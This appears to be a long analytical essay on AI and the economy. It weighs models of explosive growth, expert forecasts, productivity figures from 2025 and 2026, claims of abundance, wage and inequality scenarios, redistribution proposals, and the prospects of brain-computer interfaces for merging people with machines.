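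When Davidson and colleagues put published estimates into their model, growth becomes explosive once AI takes over only 13 per cent of tasks in every part of the economy, and 8 per cent is enough to double the steady growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times as much effect as automating one in the production of final goods, because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in hardware research. In a rough calculation that combines fully automated software research with a little automation elsewhere, the economy reaches a singularity within six years.

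However, these numbers depend on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks, which removes bottlenecks by assumption. Davidson and colleagues differ from the sceptics mainly on this assumption. The table shows how the elasticity affects total output when AI takes over 13 per cent of the economy and produces far more in that part than people did, with everything else unchanged.

| Rise in the output of the automated 13 per cent | Total output if the elasticity is 1 | Total output if the elasticity is 0.5 |
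|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 2.5 | 1.15 |
| 1 million-fold | 6.0 | 1.15 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 1.15 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the economy gains at most 15 per cent, which could hardly pay for an endless supply of new chips and AI workers. Davidson and colleagues expect bottlenecks to matter, but argue that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Clancy's example partly supports them. If robots took over 20 per cent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 2.3 per cent, each step would take less than four years instead of 23. But for growth to keep accelerating, the pace of automation would have to keep rising, or machines would have to take over every task.

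There is little evidence on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour, while Nordhaus found that it was close to 1. Both may be right, because companies can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour appear to replace each other more easily than the tasks themselves do. These estimates come from ordinary changes in prices, and nobody knows whether they would hold if the output of some tasks rose a millionfold.

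An elasticity below 1 between tasks seems more plausible. Most jobs include something that nobody can skip, and extra legal research does not replace a judge. The 13 per cent threshold is therefore probably much too low. But this does not rule out explosive growth, because the sceptics' own model also explodes once machines do everything. The dispute then comes down to how long the last tasks will take. (Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.)

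### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how much AI would affect the American economy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), which helped to run the survey.

The respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, but don't specify how widely people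 use it.

The average economist gave a 61 per cent chance to the moderate or rapid scenario. Even so, the median forecast in every group was for annual growth of 2.5 per cent, slightly above the 2 per cent that governments and private forecasters typically predict for the medium term. If the rapid scenario came true, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent, and the specialists as a whole expected about 4 per cent. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, only AI industry insiders forecast more than 4 per cent in that scenario.

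These forecasts are far below explosive growth. An economy that grows by 2.5 per cent a year is 1.9 times its original size after 25 years, and one that grows by 4 per cent is 2.7 times its original size. At 30 per cent, it would be about 700 times its original size.

Karger and colleagues also found that specialists disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. The result fits the dispute over weak links, since two people can agree that AI will do nearly everything by 2030 and still differ widely about growth.

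It also means that recent progress in AI is a poor reason to dismiss the survey. Experts may have underestimated how fast AI would improve, but the 3.5 per cent forecast already assumes rapid improvement. A better objection is that most respondents had never needed to think about an economy in which machines do nearly all the research. Economists justified their overall forecasts partly with historical growth rates, which are a poor guide to a situation with no precedent. They also considered a much wider range of outcomes plausible under the rapid scenario.

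### Productivity figures for 2025 and 2026

The latest American productivity figures are good but ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported in February that revised statistics showed only 181,000 new jobs in 2025, down from the 584,000 first announced, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace. More output from almost the same number of workers means higher productivity. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity rose about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent a year over the previous decade, and argued that the long-awaited gains from AI were becoming visible.

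The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* uses total hours worked to estimate growth in the same year at about 1.9 per cent, slightly below the long-run average of 2 per cent. It also quotes Jason Furman of Harvard, who calculated that spending on data centres and related equipment accounted for roughly 90 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025.

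In the first quarter of 2026, productivity was 2.9 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026). The asset manager doubts that AI has made many people more productive and thinks the construction of data centres explains more of the rise. Building them adds a lot to output but needs few workers, so it raises output per hour even before the centres are in use.

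So part of the increase may come from building AI rather than using it. Productivity growth that stayed high after the construction boom would be much better evidence. But even if AI caused the whole rise from 1.4 to 2.9 per cent, the economy would still be far from explosive growth.

On Noahpinion, Noah Smith wrote in July 2026 that AI was clearly more intelligent than people in many ways, but most lives looked much the same. He considered whether intelligence has diminishing returns. If people already extract most of the useful information from their data, a smarter machine can't do much better, and even a very intelligent machine can't predict a chaotic system far ahead. But Smith pointed out that companies can also build more AI whenever they like, and a million competent AI workers could be very valuable even if none of them was a genius.

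### Smith's thresholds

Smith later offered an explanation for the delay that does not require intelligence to run out of uses. On Noahpinion, he argues that other technologies have rarely raised output smoothly as they improved, though many models assume AI will. A business adopts a technology only when it becomes good enough to be worth the cost. Productivity in that business then rises very quickly, but the gains are soon complete. He calls the result "a whole bunch of little local Singularities" and cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines.

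Aircraft show how sudden such a threshold can be. Nordhaus notes that cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, whereas cutting it from one to none removes the need for a pilot. Software that flies the plane 99 per cent of the time may save the airline very little if someone still has to sit in the cockpit, but a small further improvement could save that person's whole salary.

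If Smith is right, overall growth depends on how many industries cross their thresholds at about the same time. In a hypothetical economy of 100 equal-sized industries, each doubles its output over the five years after it adopts AI. If one industry adopts AI each year, AI adds about 1 percentage point to annual growth. If 20 adopt it together, it adds about 4 points a year for five years, then nothing until more industries adopt it. Baumol's effect would make these bursts of growth smaller if people spent a smaller share of their income on whatever had become cheap.

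Smith's examples come from technologies that did a limited range of jobs, so they may understate how many industries general-purpose AI could change at once. An AI that crossed the threshold in office work could affect law, insurance, accounting and government within a few years, though surgery and construction might not change until robots improve. If he is right, steady growth in the past is also a weaker guide to the next few years, because an industry can look unaffected until shortly before its threshold.

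## Abundance, scarcity and ownership

Growth figures measure how much an economy produces, not who can afford it. The abundance forecast goes beyond output to predict that machines will make most goods and services so cheap that everyone can live well, including people who no longer have a job.

### What the optimists expect

Kurzweil expects food, clothing and housing to become cheaper, as computing has, once machines produce them. At the 2018 TED conference, he predicted that rich countries would pay everyone a universal basic income by the early 2030s, and that people would live very well on it. Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE technology competitions, argued in *Abundance* (2012), written with Steven Kotler, that scarcity is often just a lack of access. Aluminium is plentiful in the Earth's crust, but it was a precious metal until people found a cheap way to extract it. Diamandis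 expects technology to make energy easier to access too, since sunlight brings the Earth far more energy than people use.

Elon Musk makes the strongest claims about abundance. In 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI would bring a universal high income rather than a universal basic income. At an investment forum in November 2025, he said that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years and that money would eventually stop mattering, although electricity and matter would still be limited. Those limits are hard to reconcile with money not mattering, because if people want more electricity than there is, something has to determine who gets it, and prices usually do.

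The forecast of abundance has a poor record so far. In 2001, Kurzweil claimed that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year. According to FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from an American policy institute, growth exceeded that rate only twice between 2002 and 2024, during the housing bubble in 2004 and the recovery from the pandemic in 2021. Musk has forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. According to the post, even one quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 per cent would be strong evidence that something had changed, while 5 per cent would be within normal experience. Marcus wrote in 2026 that the age of abundance had certainly not arrived.

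Kurzweil replies that official statistics miss most of the gains because digital products are cheap or free. But the time American adults spent on Facebook in 2020 was worth $287 billion at the minimum wage, a little over 1 per cent of American output that year, so including it would hardly change the growth figures. FAI points out that the reply also creates a problem for the forecast. Governments can tax sales and incomes but not the pleasure of using a free app, so this kind of abundance could not pay for pensions, let alone a high income for everyone.

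### Keynes's forecast for 2030

John Maynard Keynes made a similar forecast long enough ago for us to check it. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times as well off in a hundred years, provided there were no major wars or large rise in population. They would then need to work only about 15 hours a week.

In 1930 Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced economies would rise four- to eightfold within a century. He was right about output, despite a major war and a growing population. Output per person has grown roughly fivefold in Britain since 1930 and somewhat more in the United States. His range required growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year, with no acceleration.

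Keynes was wrong to predict a 15-hour week. Full-time employees in both countries still work around 40 hours a week, compared with a little under 50 when he wrote. A 15-hour week was possible, but on the whole people earned more instead. If output per hour has risen sixfold, 15 hours of work now produce nearly twice as much as 48 hours did then.

Economists have offered several explanations for why working hours haven't fallen further. When wages rise, workers give up more pay for each free hour. But wages also rose in the early twentieth century, when working hours fell quickly, so this can't be the full explanation. People also took free time in forms that weekly hours don't measure, such as longer education and retirement. Many workers' pay rose too little for them to cut their hours. And people found new things to buy, from air travel to smartphones.

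Keynes knew that the wish to be better off than other people might have no limit. He expected people to satisfy their ordinary needs, such as food and shelter, and then turn to other things, but he seems to have underestimated how far their idea of an ordinary need would expand as they got richer. Better entertainment could still reduce working hours. FAI cites research by Aguiar and colleagues (2021), which suggests that better video games have led young men to work less.

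### What machines cannot make cheap

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch explained why growth cannot satisfy people's wish to be ahead of others. He used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on other people not having them, such as the best view of the sea or a senior post. Machines could build a million more seaside houses, but not everyone could have the one with the best view. If everyone gets a degree to compete for the same good jobs, they all spend more years studying and nobody's chances improve.

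Land, energy and raw materials are scarce for physical reasons. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5 per cent, excluding the value urban land gets from being near other people. They think the share may stay low for a long time, but would approach 100 per cent if people eventually filled the world with solar panels and robot factories.

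Other services are valuable because a person provides them. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, called these the relational sector. Machines might take over most of a doctor's tasks, for example, but patients might still pay extra to hear a diagnosis from a person. In one of his experiments, people offered much more real money for an art print by a person than for one by an AI. When the print was one of 500 copies, offers for the human version fell a lot and offers for the AI version did not change. People seemed to be paying for a connection with one artist, so the experiment may not tell us much about how they would choose an accountant.

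Cheap goods tend to push spending towards all these scarce things, which is Baumol's effect again. Suppose a household has $1,000 a week and spends $800 on machine-made goods and $200 on land and personal services. The machine-made goods then fall to a tenth of their price. If the household buys three times as many, it spends only $240 on them and has $760 left. Its neighbours also have more to spend on land and services, and nobody can make more land, so those prices rise. The household may end up spending 76 per cent of its income, instead of 20, on the same plot and the same hours of care as before. It is still better off because it has three times as many goods, but life does not feel nearly free, and the landowner gains far more.

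This result depends on how many more goods people want. If the household bought ten times as many goods, it would divide its spending in the same proportions as before. If it bought twelve times as many, only 4 per cent of its spending would go to scarce things.

Trammell expects people to keep buying machine-made things because machines also make new kinds of goods. He imagines a Mongolian economist predicting centuries ago that people would soon have enough horses, yoghurt and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny.

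Computing offers evidence for both sides. Patel cites a finding by Charles Jones that computing's share of the economy has been falling, even though the number of transistors has risen at least a trillionfold. But an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, because better models have made each hour of its use more valuable. So the future share of spending on people depends partly on demand for products that do not exist yet, and nobody can measure that demand.

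### Pay when machines can do any job

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to pay once AI can do all useful work, given enough computing power. Suppose that replacing an accountant for an hour takes computing power that could otherwise produce $40 of output. No employer will pay an accountant more than $40 an hour, because the machine would be cheaper. But computing power is limited and has other uses, so an accountant who charges less is still worth hiring. AI that can do every job therefore caps pay without reducing it to zero.

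Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy needs ever more of it to keep growing, as with energy or science. In his model, machines eventually do all such work, though people may do some of it alongside them. He calls work supplementary if growth can continue without more of it, such as hospitality, crafts and judging court cases. People may keep some of these jobs to themselves, but only where their pay is so low that replacing them would waste computing power. Restrepo raises this only as a possibility, though Fortune (2026) reported it as a prediction that machines will never take over most human work.

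Once machines do all the bottleneck work, people's output adds to the output from computing. In the next table, all workers together can do the work of 100 units of computing power, and each unit produces $1.

| Computing power (units) | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50 per cent |
| 1,000 | $1,100 | $100 | 9 per cent |
| 10,000 | $10,100 | $100 | 1 per cent |
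| 1 million | $1,000,100 | $100 | 0.01 per cent |

Nobody's pay falls in this example. Labour's share falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not.

The world's computers could take a while to match the combined capacity of all human brains. Restrepo uses 2023 data to put current computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second, and puts a human brain's at between 10^16 and 10^18. By those figures, the computers together equaled between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Their capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match 8 billion people, assuming that an AI needs about as much computing power as a brain to do the same work.

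In his model, output grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does research. He finds no growth explosion, but he assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate. Davidson and colleagues find an explosion partly because they assume that a richer economy can buy chips faster.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up poorer than before AGI, since they could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. He acknowledges the argument fails if the economy needs other scarce inputs, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

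Individual workers can lose in any case, and how suddenly depends on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of computing power, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If it is plentiful and the limit is finding the right algorithms, pay can jump up or down with each breakthrough. Workers whose last remaining task is automated always take a sudden pay cut.

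### The race between automation and investment

Wages can do much worse in the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). The model ranks tasks by how much computing they take, and machines gradually take over harder ones. Automation lowers pay by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. Investment in more machines raises pay, because it increases demand for people to do the tasks machines cannot.

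Workers earn more than machines only while they are scarcer relative to the tasks each group does. If there are ten machines for every worker, and each machine can do as much as a worker on an automated task, workers stop earning more once machines can do about 91 per cent (10/11) of all tasks. In one such example, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 per cent.

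Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
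| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some stay too hard | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Output grows by about 2 per cent a year in the first scenario and eventually by 18 per cent in the two AGI scenarios. With the assumed numbers, wages collapse to nearly two-thirds below their starting level, which is what people would earn with no machines at all.

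That makes Restrepo's guarantee much less reassuring. The pre-AGI economy in his comparison has no computing power, so he compares future wages with what people can produce on their own. Today's workers earn far more because they use machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, the yearly rent on a machine starts at about 16 per cent of its price and reaches 50 per cent after full automation. At that rent, workers who wanted to carry on as before could not afford the same equipment.

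Slower automation can therefore be better for workers. With the same numbers, wages grow fastest in the long run, at 18 per cent a year, if machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. If they take over more than 18 per cent a year, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek adds that wages may decline even if machines never take over every task.

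Society could slow automation by reserving what Korinek calls "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people. But when he and Suh model slower automation in their baseline AGI scenario, choosing the pace that maximises wage growth, the economy eventually gives up almost all the output that full automation would have produced.

Wages could also recover if AI automated research, because better technology would raise how much everyone produces. But if land or minerals limit production, wages eventually fall even under business as usual, peaking after about ten years if such resources take 10 per cent of income. Korinek and Suh do not combine these two effects, so they cannot say which would be stronger. They also show that if people differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group at the top could earn ever more while most people's pay collapses.

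### Who would own the machines

If most income comes from owning machines, inequality depends on who owns them. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. As capital accumulated, its returns therefore fell and wages rose. In their view, once machines can run without workers, this no longer happens and Piketty's argument starts to apply.

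Wealth is already distributed much less equally than income. The Gini index runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Poorer families' main asset is often a home, which would gain little value from automation. The typical American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so very little of its price reflects the value of land that a robot factory could use.

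Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose that two families start out equally rich and earn 20 per cent a year on their wealth. If one reinvests three-quarters of its income and the other reinvests half, the first will be about nine times as rich as the second after 50 years. In the past, people without wealth could catch up by earning wages, and poor countries could catch up by importing machines for their workers to use. Trammell and Patel expect that neither will remain possible.

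Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot, but thinks it would reach 100 per cent only under extreme assumptions. However many machines already existed, a new one would still have to earn enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want. Fast progress raises the amount it must earn, because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. If a chip loses 30 per cent of its value in a year and savers want a 5 per cent return, it must earn 35 per cent of its price. If it loses half its value, it must earn 55 per cent. Albrecht suggests that capital's share might instead settle at around 60 or 70 per cent.

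This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share will reach zero, but a weaker response to the worry about inequality. Labour's share would still halve if capital's rose from 40 to 70 per cent.

Demand for human services could also keep labour's share of income up. Trammell replies that some rich people never tire of investing. If they save the most, they will eventually have most of the wealth, and they will spend it on machines. Patel adds that the richest people already leave most of their money in companies that build things like data centres. Trammell's argument seems strong over centuries but weaker over decades, when most spending would still come from people who like being served by other people.

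A commenter on the essay doubted that human owners would keep their share, because AI systems would understand new kinds of assets before people did and could end up owning them. The commenter also criticised Trammell and Patel's suggestion that ordinary people might keep political power because they could still cause great destruction, for instance with biological weapons. Such weapons threaten people much more than machines, and a state that feared them would have a reason to control its citizens more tightly. This criticism seems right, and it leaves the essay without a good account of why democracy would survive.

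### Sharing the gains

Trammell treats what to tax and what to hand out as separate questions. The next table lists the main proposals for what to hand out, with Imas's comments.

| Proposal | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | The state pays everyone a regular sum | People depend on whoever is in power |
| Negative income tax | The state tops up low incomes to a guaranteed minimum | A later government can abolish it |
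| Universal basic capital | Everyone receives shares or other assets | It takes time to pay off, and the chosen companies may fail |

The cost of a universal high income, as a share of output, depends almost entirely on growth. Paying $60,000 a year to each of America's roughly 270 million adults would cost about $16 trillion, around half of what the country now produces. If output rose tenfold, the same payments would take about 5 per cent of it, although $60,000 might then buy much less land or personal care than it does today.

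At that point, a tax on natural resources could nearly pay for it if they still earned about 5 per cent of income. Such a tax would not discourage investment, since landowners cannot reduce the amount of land or move it abroad. But it would not stop fortunes from growing, because most wealth would be in machines. Preventing poverty in a very rich economy is therefore much easier than limiting inequality.

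To limit inequality, Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital and especially on large inheritances. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances probably discourages saving less than other wealth taxes do. They admit that taxing capital would slow growth and drive investment abroad. An investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one if the return is 5 per cent, but a year at most if it is 100 per cent. The tax would therefore need international agreement, but a country that refused to join might attract so many machines that it outgrew all the others.

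Albrecht objects that a capital tax would hurt workers as long as they still work with machines, because less investment means lower wages. This is a serious problem for introducing the tax early, before the owners of capital become too powerful to tax. A flat consumption tax would not discourage investment, because it takes the same proportion whether people spend now or later, but it would leave ownership as concentrated as before. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the income from it. Trammell suggests that a government could use a broad tax to buy shares and give them to everyone. However, ordinary share funds would miss much of the gain, because privately held firms now account for 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000.

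People might also need help before abundance arrives. In the "messy middle" scenario Molly Kinder describes, AI replaces many workers without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Imas and Trammell think this is unlikely, since AI would have to be good enough to replace people but hardly any cheaper. Imas worries more about slow displacement. A sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would be a national emergency, and governments can respond quickly to those, as they did during the pandemic. But American telephone operators lost their jobs to machines over about twenty years, too gradually to cause an emergency, and many ended up in work that paid less.

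## Merging people with machines

If machines could do every job, people who stayed as they are would have to live on what they owned or what a government chose to give them. Kurzweil forecasts that people will instead connect machines to their brains and so take part in the growth of intelligence.

### From medical implants to a mostly artificial mind

Merging people with machines starts with devices that surgeons already implant. Cochlear implants send sound to the auditory nerve, and deep brain stimulators reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease. Brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a machine, are meant to help people who can't move or speak.

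In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected that, by about 2030, billions of devices the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with nearby neurons, so nobody would have to open the skull. The devices could block the signals from a person's eyes and skin and replace them with signals from a virtual world.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Ray Kurzweil expects brain-computer interfaces to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He compares this to the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors about two million years ago, which he says made language, art and science possible. The skull limited that growth but would not limit computers outside the head.

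If a person merged with a computer, the brain would stay much the same while the computer improved exponentially, so the computer would eventually do most of the person's thinking. Kurzweil expects this by 2045. If the two had equal capacity in 2035 and the computer's doubled every year, the computer would have 1,024 times the brain's capacity by 2045 and would do 99.9 per cent of the thinking.

Only the medical implants exist so far. Nobody has sent working devices of this kind through the capillaries of a human brain, and Kurzweil's original date for them is only about four years away.

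### Why merger and not replacement

Kurzweil sees no clear line between people and their tools. A paralysed person wants an implant in order to speak, an older person wants one to restore a failing memory, and a healthy person then wants a better memory too. People who refuse implants fall behind. If this continues, the most intelligent beings will be people who have changed a lot, and there will be no separate population of machines to replace them.

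Sam Altman made a related argument in a 2017 essay, claiming that "the merge has already started" with phones, social media and search engines (quoted in Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink*, 2026). He also thought a merger was probably the best outcome available, since two species that want the same things are likely to come into conflict.

That is a reason to want a merger, but it doesn't make one likely. Kurzweil's argument from incentives is better, but it doesn't rule out replacement. A company that could connect an AI to a brain could also run the AI without one. He predicts human-level AI in 2029 and a link to the cortex in the 2030s, so independent machines would come first. They might help develop the link, but doctors would still have to test it on volunteers, which takes years.

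### Brain implants in late 2026

Several companies and universities have put implants in people. The table covers three of the companies and Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded. Merge Labs hopes to avoid implants in brain tissue.

| Company | People implanted | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | More than 30 | Controlling computers and robot arms; restoring speech | Has permission for a larger trial in ALS |
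| Synchron | 10 with its first device, and some with its second | Sending simple commands to a computer | Has paused trials of its second device |
| Paradromics | First long-term implant in June 2026 | Restoring speech | Early trial at three American hospitals |
| Merge Labs | None announced | Eventually, connecting anyone's brain to AI | Research, on a timescale of decades |

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, has the most participants of the three. Reuters reported that it had 21 participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. Its robot sews thin threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns the brain's signals into commands. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down. The implant lets him move a cursor, though Vance, in *The Merge*, calls him the closest thing we have to a cyborg.

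In November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin a "pivotal" trial of its brain implant, the kind of trial the agency requires before a company can sell a device (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The participants will have ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the company did not announce the trial's size or length and that the device is still experimental.

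Synchron avoids brain surgery by threading a mesh tube through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. In its earlier American trial, six patients went a year without a serious adverse event related to the device, according to Medical Device Network's *Synchron’s BCI meets primary endpoint in feasibility trial*. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports that the company paused trials of the second version because of a fault in the cable that carries signals from the implant, though the company said it had found no safety problem.

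The most impressive results are in speech. The first participant in Paradromics' trial is a 68-year-old woman whose disease makes her speech hard to understand. More than 400 electrodes pick up her attempts to form individual sounds, and AI assembles these into words and sentences (News India Times, *She lost her voice. A brain implant figures out what she wants*). She can now send text messages and make phone calls, according to Paradromics (2026). At the University of California, Davis, a man with ALS has used a different implant at home for two years to speak with 99 per cent accuracy, and he works full time (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*).

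Doctors still know little about the long-term safety of brain-computer implants. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) found that studies were small, sometimes counted the same people twice and often lacked long-term follow-up. Neuralink says its device has caused no serious adverse events, but some of the electrode threads in Arbaugh's brain came out within weeks. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports the company's claim that later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants.

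All these trials test implants meant to restore abilities lost to illness or injury. None tests whether an implant makes a healthy person think better, as Kurzweil's forecast assumes. A dying or paralysed patient may reasonably accept risks that a healthy person would not, so a successful medical device could still be far from ready to sell to consumers.

### Ten bits a second

People who want to merge with machines often say that the body is a slow connection to a fast brain. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister tested this idea in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) by estimating how fast people convey information in many activities. They got about 10 bits a second nearly every time.

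A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. English letters carry only about 1 bit each, because a reader can usually guess much of what comes next. A fast typist who types 120 five-letter words a minute produces 10 letters a second, or about 10 bits a second.

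The next table applies the same rule to speech and to implants that produce text.

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by implant, with few errors | 22 | 1.8 |
| Fastest typing reported by Neuralink | 40 | 3.3 |
| Fast speech implant, 2023 | 78 | 6.5 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 20 |

The slowest implant in the table got only 1.6 per cent of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The speech implant, which a team at the University of California, San Francisco, tested in one woman, got about a quarter of words wrong, so its true rate was lower than 6.5. Estimates for ordinary speech also vary. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) put it at about 39 bits a second across 17 languages, a figure that is high partly because they used only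 the preceding syllable to judge how predictable each new one was. Even by the lower estimate, talking is faster than any of these implants.

Implants do better at moving a cursor. Able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse. Several Neuralink participants have done at least as well, including one who passed 10 bits a second within his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relays Neuralink's own figures. But these results aren't directly comparable with the figures for text, because the cursor tests treat every target as equally likely, so picking one square out of 1,024 counts as 10 bits.

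Cursor rates have risen modestly. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives rates of 1.4 to 3.7 bits a second for three volunteers in a 2017 study at Stanford. Going from 3.7 to 10 bits a second in nine years means doubling about every six years, far slower than computing. Musk has predicted that implants will beat the old records by orders of magnitude.

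Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims a much higher figure, more than 200 bits a second on the company's own benchmark. This is the rate at which the device can transfer information, not a speed at which a person has communicated.

### Is the slow part the connection or the brain?

Zheng and Meister's comparison with the senses is a good reason to think the limit is in the brain. They estimate that our senses collect about a billion bits a second, or 100 million times as much as our behaviour expresses. Our eyes already deliver far more than we can use, so it isn't obvious what a faster connection into the brain would add.

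Jiang suggests that people's speed might be limited by how fast they make decisions. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn. Each turn involves many muscles and constant correction by touch and sight, but practised routines handle these details. An implant could carry out the decision faster, but it wouldn't help the person reach it sooner.

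The need to choose what to say also limits communication. An implant that detected every word active in the brain's language areas would also pick up words the person was only reading or had decided not to say. Predictive software can reduce the delay, as it does on a phone, but the user still has to confirm that the result is what they meant. Zheng and Meister suggest, half jokingly, that a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might communicate about as fast as a phone call.

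Instant learning looks harder still. A pianist's skill depends on hand size, muscle strength and years of correcting mistakes by ear. Copying one pianist's brain activity into another person would not adjust it to that person's hands. Jiang thinks stimulation could speed up practice, but leaves open whether an implant could ever write facts or abstract ideas into a brain.

The evidence for a limit in the brain is incomplete, however, because nearly all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies. Jiang accepts that they can't exclude a faster stream of thought that is never expressed. Some tasks also need more than 10 bits a second because the body normally handles the details. Paradromics estimates that coordinating the joints takes 465 bits a second, so a faster implant could make a robot arm much easier to control even if its user made decisions no faster.

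Kurzweil could also reply that he is proposing a direct link between a computer and the cortex, like the one between the two halves of the brain. Those halves communicate through about 200 million nerve fibres, and nobody has to put thoughts into words to send them across. With such a link, the computer's contributions might feel like the person's own ideas. The limit of 10 bits a second on deliberate choices would not apply to communication of that kind.

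This is the best case for the merger, but it requires a connection far beyond anything that exists. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. If a link on the scale of those nerve fibres needed one electrode per fibre, the number of electrodes would have to double 17 to 18 times. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Körding found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, the link would take more than 120 years. To build it by 2045, engineers would have to double the number of electrodes about every 13 months.

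Blood-cell-sized devices would be a new technology and might not follow the old trend, as Kurzweil would presumably argue. Merge Labs is also trying a new approach, using molecules and ultrasound to communicate with neurons without implants in brain tissue. Its timescale of decades seems more realistic than Kurzweil's. The brain is probably the main limit on communication and deliberate decisions, but nobody has built a connection good enough to find out whether it would also be the main limit on a direct extension of the cortex.

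### The slowest part of the system

Even with a perfect connection, the brain would hold back the much faster machine it was joined to. If the artificial part of a merged person takes a tenth of a second to work out a plan and the brain takes a second to approve it, the artificial part is idle 91 per cent of the time. Making that part a thousand times faster would shorten the whole process by only 9 per cent.

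A person merged with an AI system could copy the software, but not the brain that has to approve the software's plans. An AI system without a brain attached would not have to wait for that approval, and its owner could run a thousand copies of it.

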